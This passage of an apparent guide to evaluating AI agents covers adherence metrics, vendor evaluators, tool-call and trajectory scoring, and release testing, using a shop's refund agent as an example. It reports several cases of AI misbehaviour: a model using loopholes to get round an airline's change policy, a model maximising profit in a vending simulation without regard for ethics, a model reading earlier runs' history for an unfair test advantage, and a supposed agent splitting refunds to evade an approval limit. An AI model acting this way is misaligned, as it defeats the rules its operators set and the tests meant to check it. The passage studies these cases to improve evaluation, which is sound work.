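The researchers applied these checks to τ-bench runs that had already passed, using GPT-5 as the judge. They added two more checks, on whether the agent respected the user's stated preferences and whether it answered their questions, and counted a run as clean only if it passed all six.

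| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed and clean | Airline: passed | Airline: passed and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, and Mistral's lead over Kimi in the shop disappeared. A company choosing between the two on completion alone would have picked Mistral, which broke more rules.

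The method counts a slightly wrong statement about baggage the same as an unauthorised payment, so the figures are less alarming than they look. In the airline tasks, forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, and misstatements of policy another 30%. The researchers read all 131 flawed airline successes and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. That check covers false alarms but not violations the judge missed, so the true share could be higher. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

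The shop would probably do better to separate these results by type of rule than to combine them into one overall number. A single breach of a rule about money or identity deserves an investigation, while for rules about wording the shop can track how often breaches occur.

### Microsoft's metric changed under the same name

In 2025, Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview)* described task adherence as a check that an agent had stayed on track. The agent's response was scored from 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3. In the document's example, however, the judge scores the quality of an answer. A user asks how to look after a rose garden in summer, and the agent advises watering the roses regularly and trimming them occasionally. The judge gives the response 2, a fail, because it lacks detail.

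The 2026 version gives a pass or a fail depending on whether the agent's actions followed its rules. The short answer about roses breaks no rule, so it should now pass unless the system message asked for detailed advice.

Adherence scores based on an old and a new definition can agree by coincidence and then move in opposite directions. Suppose 80 of the refund agent's 100 conversations are faultless, 10 follow the rules but end in a curt, incomplete reply, and 10 end in an excellent reply after the agent skipped the identity check. A judge using the old definition fails the curt replies, and a judge using the new one fails the skipped checks, so both report 90%. The shop then releases a version that always checks identity but gives curt, incomplete replies in 20 of 100 conversations. The old score falls to 80% and the new one rises to 100%.

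A chart that joins the two versions in one line would therefore be misleading, and rescaling the old scores can't fix it, because they measured something else. If the shop has kept its traces, it can run the new judge on the old conversations. Otherwise it should start a new line and record which version of the evaluator produced each score. The change is easy to miss because the sample output in the current documentation still includes a threshold of 3, from a scale the metric no longer uses.

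The new definition is better because, under the old one, a team that saw a low score couldn't tell whether its agent was breaking rules or writing thin answers, and those problems need different fixes.

### Amazon's goal success rate

In *How it works*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, instead treats end-to-end task completion and goal attainment as the same thing, and measures it with a built-in metric called goal success rate. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from AWS, documents an evaluator of the same name in more detail. The judge reads every message and tool call, then gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole conversation.

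In the basic mode, the judge infers the user's goals from the conversation and passes the conversation only if the agent achieved all of them. In the documentation's example, a user asks for a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent finds several and asks whether to book one. If the conversation ends there, it fails because no flight was booked. This is a strict but reasonable measure of completion. It doesn't check whether the agent followed the rules, so a $140 refund without approval would pass, and a correct refusal on day 40 would probably fail.

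Developers can instead write assertions, which are plain statements of what should happen. AWS's *Dataset evaluations* describes the same option for its hosted service. For the late request, the shop could write that the agent must check identity, decline the refund and explain the 30-day limit. The refusal would then pass, and the metric would cover adherence as well as completion.

The two modes can therefore give different results for the same conversation. A sample set of assertions in the Strands documentation requires the agent to confirm the destination and date and to give "a booking confirmation or next steps". An agent that listed flights and offered to book one could satisfy those assertions but would fail in the basic mode. Anyone comparing two goal success rates needs to know which mode produced each one. Live conversations will mostly need the basic mode because they come without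 prepared answers.

None of these AWS scores is directly comparable with Microsoft's. The basic mode is closest to Microsoft's task completion, and the closest match to its task adherence is whatever rules a developer writes into the assertions. AWS's scores may also shift over time, because AWS plans to keep improving its built-in evaluators, which customers cannot change. A team that needs a stable measure for several years could write a custom evaluator and choose its prompt and model.

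### When the instructions are the problem

An adherence score depends on the quality of the instructions. The shop's rule allows refunds "only within 30 days of delivery". If a customer asks for a $140 refund on day 29 and a person approves it on day 31, the rule doesn't settle whether the agent may pay. Two careful judges could disagree, so the agent's result would depend on which one the shop used. Anthropic's test for a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it works just as well for a rule.

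Instructions can also conflict. If the shop told the agent to resolve every complaint in one conversation, but approval for expensive items took a day, the agent would break one of the two rules whenever a complaint involved an expensive item. The shop could say which rule takes priority, and let the judge return "unclear rule" as a third verdict. Many such verdicts would be a good reason to rewrite the instructions.

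Graders sometimes penalise agents for following instructions. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found faulty tasks in one of its own benchmarks. Agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, Claude models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

A harmful instruction causes the opposite problem, because an agent that follows it gets a good score. In the vending machine simulation, the instruction was to maximise the bank balance after one year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. TechRadar attributes the win to Claude taking the instruction literally, with no regard for customer satisfaction or basic ethics. An adherence judge given only that instruction would have little reason to fail Claude.

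The refund agent would be in the same position if the shop told it to deny that refunds exist until a customer asked twice. Microsoft's 2025 list of safety evaluators covers harms such as violence, self-harm and hateful content, and none is designed to catch a dishonest returns policy. The shop needs someone to review the instructions themselves, because a high adherence score isn't evidence that customers are treated fairly.

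Cao and colleagues note that their method can't detect violations of the unwritten norms that experts follow. For example, the shop's policy has no rule against arguing with a customer whose kettle gave them an electric shock, because no human employee would need one.

### The basic economy loophole

The hardest case is an agent that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. In the flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed", the airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, and the grader expected the agent to refuse. But the policy let passengers change cabin and allowed flight changes in the higher cabins, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight.

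Anthropic has published two different readings of this solution. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it insightful and legitimate, and says the benchmark counted it as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it. The model read the policy closely, stayed within its wording and noted that the change would cost the customer more. On this reading, the agent should pass on both completion and adherence, and the answer key is at fault.

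Anthropic's system card for the model, its technical report on capabilities and safety, is more cautious. It describes the model as following the letter of its instructions but not their spirit, apparently out of sympathy for users in distress. When a simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking". It also found a second route, which was to cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. After an upgrade and a flight change, it could move the passenger back to the cheaper cabin. On this reading, the model passes on task completion but fails on adherence, because the airline had wanted to prevent the change by any route.

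The original τ-bench paper gives some support to the favourable reading. In its airline example, the agent has to refuse to change a basic economy flight and then propose cancelling and rebooking. If the benchmark's designers regarded that as good service, it's hard to fault a model for proposing it. But an agent that works around rules for sympathetic customers is a risk for any company that handles money. The refund agent could avoid the $100 approval limit by splitting a $140 refund into two of $70, which no shop would want.

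Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, including how they treated loopholes, and the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost the same on the original tasks but rose only to 77.4%, so the faults had hidden a real difference between the two models. The corrections also covered several other problems, so the loopholes account for only part of the change. Anthropic advised against using the original airline section to measure adherence or compare models.

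When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct ones, the model stopped using the loopholes. The shop could similarly require a person's approval whenever the refunds on one order total more than $100, however the agent divides them. A judge would then have a clear rule to apply, and code could check most of it.

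## Did the agent use its tools correctly?

An agent can reach the right result through bad tool calls, or misreport what it found after making every call correctly. Tool use has several parts that can fail separately. Microsoft has evaluators for most of them, and its tool call accuracy evaluator combines several of them into one score. The table shows how the refund agent could fail at each part.

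| Part | How the refund agent could fail | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | It calls create_replacement for a customer who chose a refund | A judge, or code if the test specifies the right tool |
| Filling in the parameters | It enters $450 instead of $45 | Code for the structure, often a judge for the meaning |
| Getting the call to work | submit_refund times out | Code |
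| Using the result | get_refund_status returns "pending" and the agent tells the customer that the refund is complete | Usually a judge |
| Avoiding waste | It looks up the same order five times | Code can count the calls, but a judge may have to decide which ones the task needed |

A simple program can count some tool-use faults. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) measures the share of calls that are to tools that don't exist, and the share that the software rejects because of malformed syntax or invalid arguments.

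Choosing among real tools is harder to score, and it gets harder for the agent as the number of tools grows. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on live services that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Accuracy fell by 16 to 23 percentage points when agents had to find the right ones in a catalogue of 1,168 tools instead of a smaller pool. The shop's agent has only five tools, so its choice is much easier.

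Parameters need closer inspection. Microsoft's tool input accuracy evaluator passes a run only if every parameter meets six criteria. If submit_refund takes an order number and an amount in dollars, the criteria work roughly like this:

- **Groundedness:** the order number comes from the conversation or an earlier tool result, and the agent did not invent it.
- **Type compliance:** the amount is the number 45, not the words "forty-five".
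- **Format compliance:** the order number follows the shop's format, such as "KT-1042" and not "order 1042".
- **Required parameters:** the call includes both the order number and the amount.
- **No unexpected parameters:** the agent has not added a field that the tool doesn't define.
- **Value appropriateness:** the amount makes sense for the request, so a single $45 kettle doesn't lead to a $90 refund.

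Code can check types, formats, and missing or extra parameters against the tool's definition if the definition is precise. In Microsoft's sample data, a user asks for a flight next Monday, and the agent calls search_flights with the date "next Monday", although the tool's description asks for YYYY-MM-DD. The definition declares the date's type only as text, so a program that checked the declared types would accept the call. In the same sample, the agent also tells the user that it has booked the flight, when it has only searched for one.

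Code can also partly check groundedness by searching the trace for the order number. It takes judgement to decide whether $45 is the right amount when only the kettle's lid is broken. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, say that the field had no standard benchmark for tool calling partly because it is hard to decide when a call is valid.

A tool call that runs without an error can still be wrong. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the payment system still reports a success. Calls can also fail when the agent has done nothing wrong, for example because the payment system is down. Microsoft's tool call success evaluator checks only for technical errors, so it is more useful for monitoring the tools than for judging the agent.

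Repeated calls take time and cost money, but only some of them do harm. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, reports the time taken and the number of tool calls, model calls and tokens for every evaluation. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, these figures never determine whether a run passes, and the software rejects any threshold set for them. That is reasonable for get_order, since looking up an order twice does no damage, but submit_refund needs a stricter check.

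### Comparing a run with an expected sequence

When a test's designers know which calls the agent should make, code can compare the actual sequence with the expected one. Microsoft calls this metric task navigation efficiency. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* calls the sequence a trajectory and has a separate metric for each kind of comparison. Both companies offer the same three kinds of match:

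- An exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing extra.
- An in-order match requires all the expected calls in the right order, but allows extra calls.
- An any-order match requires all the expected calls, but ignores their order and allows extra calls.

A run can also get a score between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match an expected call, and recall is the share of expected calls that the agent made. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

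For the broken kettle, the expected sequence is verify_identity, get_order, submit_refund, get_refund_status. Consider three runs that depart from it:

- **Run A** looks up the order twice: verify_identity, get_order, get_order, submit_refund, get_refund_status.
- **Run B** opens the order before checking identity: get_order, verify_identity, submit_refund, get_refund_status.
- **Run C** pays twice and never checks the payment: verify_identity, get_order, submit_refund, submit_refund.

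The scores below compare only the names of the tools, and let each expected call match once.

| Run | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeats get_order | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| B: reads the order first | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: refunds twice, no status check | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

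Four of the five calls in Run A match, so its precision is 0.8. The extra call did no harm, but exact match gives this run the same score as one that makes a double payment.

Run B has a perfect F1 even though the agent opened a customer's order before identifying who was asking. Precision and recall don't measure the sequence of tool calls, so they can't show that the agent broke the rule to establish identity first.

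Run C cost the shop $90 for a $45 kettle, but its F1 of 0.75 doesn't look especially alarming. If the agent adds the missing status check at the end, the run passes both the in-order and any-order matches, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, and its F1 rises to 0.89. Run A has the same results, so these metrics don't distinguish paying twice from checking the order twice.

Google's definition of precision is even looser. It counts how many of the agent's actions also appear in the reference sequence, then divides by the total number of actions. Read literally, this counts both of Run C's submit_refund calls as correct, so Runs A and C would both have a precision of 1. Google also has a metric that checks whether the agent used a particular tool, but not how many times. Microsoft reports precision, recall and F1 without documenting how it counts repeated calls. Before relying on any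 of these metrics, a team could test it on a trace with a duplicate payment.

Other formulas have different weaknesses. The sequence similarity measure in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* finds the longest series of expected calls that appear in the right order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the longer of the expected and actual sequences. Run B drops to 0.75 because of its order problem, but Run C also scores 0.75. The paper's prefix match measures how much of the expected sequence an agent followed before first departing from it. Run C scores higher than Run A on this measure, despite paying twice, because it departs later.

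Comparing only tool names also misses errors in the parameters. In one of Google's sample records, the agent should have switched off device_2 but switched off device_3. It called the right tool, so only a comparison of the inputs reveals the mistake. Microsoft accepts a plain list of expected tool names, and a $450 refund for the kettle would match such a list perfectly. Developers can add expected parameters, but the documented format has one set for each tool name, so it offers no obvious way to describe refunds on two different orders.

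Strict comparison of parameters has a drawback too, because it can reject correct calls. If create_replacement includes a free-text note for the warehouse, "arrived broken" and "damaged in transit" are equally good, but an exact comparison would reject one of them. It makes more sense to compare order numbers and amounts exactly and leave free text to a judge.

ADK uses the exact match by default, comparing tool names, parameters and order. It scores each turn of the conversation 1 or 0 and averages the scores. If the agent makes the expected calls in two of three turns but pays twice in the other, the conversation scores 0.67. A team that sets a pass mark of 0.6, perhaps to tolerate harmless variation, would pass that conversation.

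### When the path matters

Anthropic prefers to grade results because it found tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid and brittle. In the kettle example, a careful agent might call get_refund_status before paying, in case a colleague has already refunded the order. This improves on the expected sequence but fails an exact match. If get_order also displays payments, the agent might confirm the refund by calling get_order again instead of get_refund_status. That run fails all three kinds of match, even though the customer has the money and the agent has confirmed it.

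Some procedures, however, have a required order. LangChain suggests its strict mode for cases such as looking up a policy before authorising something, and its unordered mode for gathering information. ADK's documentation recommends the exact match for workflows that require specific calls in a specific order, and for tasks where a small deviation can change the result. Run B is an example, because checking the final records would reveal nothing wrong.

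The two sides differ mainly in how much of the agent's path they think a test should prescribe. Anthropic's own refund test requires an identity check as well as the right final records, and its example for a coding agent requires the agent to read the relevant files, edit a file and run the tests. Neither example prescribes a complete path. Whoever writes a test can decide for each step whether to require it.

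DynamicMCPBench does this with code. Each task has a set of checkpoints, and a program checks four things:

- The agent achieved each required effect, using any tool from a list of interchangeable ones and with suitable parameters.
- The values that the task should produce appear.
- The agent avoided forbidden actions, which the benchmark calls minefields.
- Steps that must come in a certain order did so, while the rest could come in any order.

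Of the 4,651 checkpoints that require a particular effect, 15.5% accept two or more tools, and some accept as many as twelve. Any path passes if it achieves the required effects without breaking the other rules. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator*, part of its tools for app developers, takes a similar approach. It supports ordered steps, unordered steps and disallowed tools, and gives both a strict and a partial result.

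For the refund agent, the rules might be:

- verify_identity must return a match before the agent calls get_order or submit_refund.
- The agent must not repeat submit_refund for the same item unless a status check shows that the first attempt failed.
- After a refund, the agent must confirm the payment with get_refund_status or any other tool that shows it.
- The agent must not call create_replacement for a customer who chose a refund.

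Code can check all of these except the customer's choice, which a judge has to read from the conversation. Run A now passes, because nothing forbids a second look at the order. Run B fails for opening the order too early, and Run C fails for paying twice and for not confirming the payment. The agent that checked for an earlier refund and the one that confirmed the payment through get_order both pass. These verdicts match what the shop cares about much better than F1 does.

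The rule about repeated refunds needs careful wording. UiPath, an automation software company, documents a check that a tool was called exactly once, which would catch the double payment in Run C. But if submit_refund times out, the agent can't tell whether the money went through. The shop would want it to call get_refund_status and try again if it finds no payment. An agent that did this would fail the check for calling submit_refund twice, as would one that wrongly retried without checking the status. A simple count can't distinguish the two because it ignores the status check between the calls.

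Explicit rules still require someone to list the interchangeable tools in advance, and an agent that uses a suitable tool missing from the list will fail unfairly. DynamicMCPBench has an optional judge that can accept an unlisted tool if it has the same effect. The researchers left it off for all their reported results, so none of those scores depended on a model's opinion.

*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge from the start. The judge receives a reference path, with a note that it is not the only valid solution. It separately assesses whether the agent chose reasonable tools, called them in a reasonable order and used the results correctly, then gives a score from 0 to 10. This penalizes unexpected solutions less. However, a run that is mostly correct "with only minor omissions" can score 7 or 8, and a judge might well consider a skipped identity check minor if the customer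 turned out to be genuine.

Teams can also turn each rule into a yes-or-no question for a judge. One of ADK's examples asks whether the agent called a geocoding tool before a weather tool. ADK asks the judge each question several times, takes the majority answer and averages the results across questions. With four questions, an agent that fails only the one about identity scores 0.75. For a rule like this, code is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. A judge is better for questions such as whether the agent had good reason to look up a customer's other orders.

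A team can grade both the path an agent takes and the result it reaches. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports the two separately, and uses a judge to assess the path when there is no reference path to compare it with.

### How Microsoft's tool call accuracy score changed

In the first version of Microsoft's tool call accuracy metric, a judge marked each call right or wrong, and the score was the proportion marked right, from 0 to 1. The documentation's sample output used a pass mark of 0.8, but its text gave a default of 3, which no score on that scale could reach.

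The judge scored each call without access to the others in the same turn. In Run C, each submit_refund call has the right amount and is a sensible response to a customer who wants a refund, so the judge would probably pass both. Runs A and B would probably also get full marks, because each of their calls is reasonable on its own. A missing call, such as the status check in Run C, couldn't lower the score, because the judge scored only the calls the agent made.

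Version 1.9.0 of the Python library, released on 2 July 2025, changed this. According to the release notes in Microsoft's *Azure AI Evaluation client library for Python*, the judge now scores all the calls in a turn together, from 1 to 5. Microsoft's documentation for that version says the score depends on whether the tools were relevant and helpful, whether the parameters were correct, and how many calls were missing or excessive. A score of 3 passes by default.

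The new version is clearly better but, as with task adherence, old and new scores aren't comparable. An old score of 0.8 meant that one call in five was wrong, whereas a new score of 4 is a judge's overall rating of the turn. The counts that come with the rating may be more useful than the rating. For Run C, they should show one excess call to submit_refund and one missing call to get_refund_status. The shop could raise an alert for any excess refund, even if the turn scored 3 and passed.

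Microsoft's .NET library has a third version of the metric. According to Microsoft's documentation, tool call accuracy there is either true or false, and it is false if a call is irrelevant or contains information that isn't in the conversation. A company that uses both Python and .NET could therefore have two metrics with the same name but different scales.

The evaluators also handle some tools poorly. Microsoft's current documentation advises against using tool call accuracy, tool input accuracy, tool output utilization or tool call success on conversations in which the agent called any of these built-in tools: Web Search, Code Interpreter, Fabric Data Agent, SharePoint Grounding, Azure AI Search, Bing Grounding and Bing Custom Search.

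The older documentation lists all of these except Web Search as supported, so a team that set up its evaluation from that page may be relying on scores that Microsoft no longer recommends. File search, MCP tools and developer-defined functions are supported. The refund agent's five tools are all developer-defined functions, but if the shop added a web search to answer questions about courier delays, those conversations would need a different grader.

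In the older version, the evaluator gave a "pass" to a run that used an unsupported tool, with a note that it could not assess the run. Microsoft reasoned that this makes such runs easy to filter out. A team that doesn't filter them out will see an inflated score. If 20 of 100 runs use an unsupported tool and the agent passes 60 of the other 80, the dashboard shows a pass rate of 80%, but the rate among assessed runs is 75%. Microsoft recommends that developers wrap an unsupported tool in their own function so that the evaluator can assess it.

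### How well current models use tools

The data company Scale AI maintains MCP-Atlas, one of the larger tool-calling benchmarks still in regular use. It has 1,000 tasks written by people, with 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, *MCP-Atlas*, 2026). A task usually takes three to six calls. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools, including several plausible but wrong ones, and the tools it needs aren't named in the request.

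MCP-Atlas grades the agent's final answer and uses its reference paths only to diagnose failures. An LLM judge compares the answer with a list of facts, scoring each fact 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong or missing. The agent passes the task if its average score is at least 0.75.

In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a paper about advertising and for details of their own most successful campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper, but it looked for the campaign in data about construction companies and told the user that it couldn't find any campaign data. It got two of five facts right and failed with a score of 0.4. GPT-5 searched the right database, found that three campaigns tied for first place, and passed with full marks. GLM's search of the wrong data may well have run without a technical error, so developers who checked only for such errors would learn little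 about this failure.

Scale AI's leaderboard gave these results in late October 2026:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% ± 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% ± 2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% ± 2.10 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 84.5% ± 2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% ± 2.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% ± 2.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% ± 2.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% ± 3.00 |

The margins of error of the first five models overlap, so their order is uncertain. Progress has been fast, but some of the apparent gain comes from changes to the test. When the paper came out, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3%. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, began retrying calls after temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 is now listed at 69.8%, so a fair comparison puts Muse Spark 1.1 about 18 points ahead of it, rather than the 26 points implied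 by the original score.

Scale AI also sorted the failed tasks by cause. Tool use accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of each model's failures, and misunderstanding the task for most of the rest. The most common failure, at 36% on average, was calling no tools at all. Wrong parameters caused another 14.2%, and wrong conclusions from correct steps caused 8.5%. The breakdown appears next to results for older models, so today's leading models may fail differently. Microsoft's original metric would have skipped the most common failure in this breakdown, because it required at least one tool call before it could score anything.

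A high score on MCP-Atlas is good evidence that a model can find the right tools and combine their results, but much weaker evidence that it is safe with a payment system. The pass rate depends only on the final answer, so an extra call with harmful effects doesn't lower the score if the answer is right. An answer with three correct facts and one wrong one scores 0.75, which is just enough to pass. The refund agent would therefore pass if it correctly reported the order number, the price and the delivery date but was wrong about whether the refund had gone through.

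## How is an agent tested before each release?

A release test compares a new version of the agent with the current one on the same prepared tasks. Each task has a starting state, a request and a definition of success. For the broken kettle, the starting state is a database that contains the order, the request is the customer's message, and success is an identity check followed by exactly one $45 refund.

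### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams often put off writing tests because they think they need hundreds. The smaller set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. aprilk's *Evaluating AI Agents: A Practical Guide with Microsoft Foundry* (2026) suggests that five handwritten cases are enough for a first baseline. Teams can find tasks in the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already run by hand.

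The five cases in aprilk's guide are for a refund agent:

| Customer's situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A blender bought three days ago is defective | Approve |
| A jacket bought last week doesn't fit | Approve |
| The order is two years old | Refuse |
| The customer has no receipt or order number | Verify first, then refund if the purchase is confirmed |
| The customer threatens to sue | Stay professional and escalate if necessary |

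A test set needs both valid and invalid claims, because an agent that refunded everyone would score 100% on valid claims alone. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested web search in Claude. It needed some questions that require a search, such as today's weather, and others that the model should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic revised both the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right.

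The shop would benefit from writing tasks in pairs that differ in one fact, such as the same claim made on day 30 and on day 31, or refunds of $100 and $101. If the agent passes one and fails the other, the team knows which rule to look at.

Each task also needs a reference solution, a known run that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is possible. In Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. The shop could make the same mistake by requiring the agent to quote a refund number that none of its tools returns. According to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many runs more often means that the task is broken than that the agent is incapable.

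A reference solution can't show whether a grader is too lenient, so the team could also write a deliberately bad run, such as one that refunds the kettle twice, and check that the grader fails it.

### A clean copy of the shop for every run

Each run should start from the same state, in its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop's systems where no real money moves. If the runs shared a database, the first run would refund the kettle, and the agent in the second would see that refund, correctly decline to pay again, and fail the test.

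Data left over from earlier runs can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous runs. Runs that share hardware can also fail together. If the test server runs out of memory and ten runs crash, the results look like ten failures by the agent, when the cause was a single fault in the server.

The sandbox should otherwise resemble production as closely as possible. aprilk warns that a simulated tool with simplified responses, or a test set-up that skips authentication, can hide bugs the team wants to find. If a fake submit_refund always succeeded immediately, the team would never see what the agent does after a timeout.

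### Tests of new abilities and tests of old ones

Capability tests measure whether the agent can do something it has struggled with, so their pass rate should start low. Regression tests check that it can still do what it did before, so their pass rate should stay close to 100%. A task can move from the first group to the second as the agent improves. In aprilk's example, the pass rate for a new feature that escalates cases to a person starts at 40% and rises above 90% after a few rounds of work. From then on, a drop in that rate blocks the release.

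Regression and capability tasks need separate scores. Suppose the shop's agent passes all 40 regression tasks and 4 of the 10 capability tasks, for an overall score of 88%. The next version passes 7 of the capability tasks but fails 2 of the regression tasks, and the overall score rises to 90%. A team that looked only at the total would release a version that no longer does two things its customers rely on.

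A capability test becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review software company that was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short coding tasks and the model's gains were on longer ones. Even a perfect regression score of 50 passes out of 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, or about one customer in 17.

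### How much of a score is luck?

Because an agent can handle the same request differently each time, teams run each task several times and summarise the results in one of two ways. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For an agent with a 75% success rate, they diverge quickly:

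| Number of runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 6% |

pass@k suits work where someone can discard the failures, such as a programmer who asks for three versions of a function and keeps the one that works. The refund agent gets no such second chance, because a payment to the wrong person has already left the account. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect reliable service every time.

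The true value of p is unknown, so a team has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the usual estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For example, if the agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give 42%, but this overestimates pass^3 on average.

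The team should calculate pass^3 for each task and then average the results. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 75%, but its average pass^3 is 56%.

Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. If an agent passes 80% of 50 tasks, run once each, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, 11 points either way, so the agent's true success rate on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A 5-point decline could easily go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with a standard statistical test, the shop would need about 1,100 tasks for each version. Detecting the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code would take even more.

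Running both versions on the same tasks lets the team see which results changed. Suppose passes fall from 40 to 37, with five tasks newly failing and two newly passing. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 45% of the time. The lower score is therefore weak evidence of a decline, but the five new failures are worth reading. If the agent skipped the identity check in two of them, the shop has good reason to hold the release, even though the drop in score could be due to chance.

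### Simulated customers

A test conversation needs someone to play the customer, and a fixed script rarely works because its next line may not fit what the agent has just said. For example, the script's next line might be "Yes, that's the right order" when the agent has just asked whether the customer wants a refund or a new kettle. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that most such tests, like τ-bench, use a language model as the customer.

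Chong and colleagues separate the description of the customer from the task, so a team can test the same problem with an expert and a novice. If the refund agent does well with a customer who gives an order number immediately but badly with one who doesn't know what an order number is, the team can be fairly sure that the customer's behaviour made the difference.

Simulated customers are often easier to serve than people. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from the original τ-bench, and had 31 language models play the same parts. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

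Simulated users also wrote differently from people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. Simulators also seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. This makes the agent's job easier, because it rarely has to ask for missing details or deal with an irritated customer.

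More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. With a prompt based on the study's findings, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more human, but others became less so.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If the shop upgraded its simulated customer between two releases, it could mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in its agent.

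*Lost in Simulation* also tested 18 of the tasks with people from four countries. Among American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team that tested with only one simulated customer with one writing style could not detect this difference.

The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five. Chance probably explains part of the first gap. The researchers had sorted the tasks by those same five runs, and if the agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better on new attempts.

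These studies probably overstate how badly agents do with real customers. The participants were acting out instructions, and someone pretending to want a blue jacket may forget to mention the colour. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulators. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had marked as failures. Some had presumably accepted a reasonable alternative, although others may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong record.

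Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Before each major release, the shop could ask a few employees who didn't build the agent to play customers. It could also instruct the simulator to withhold the order number until the agent asks for it.

### When the test is wrong

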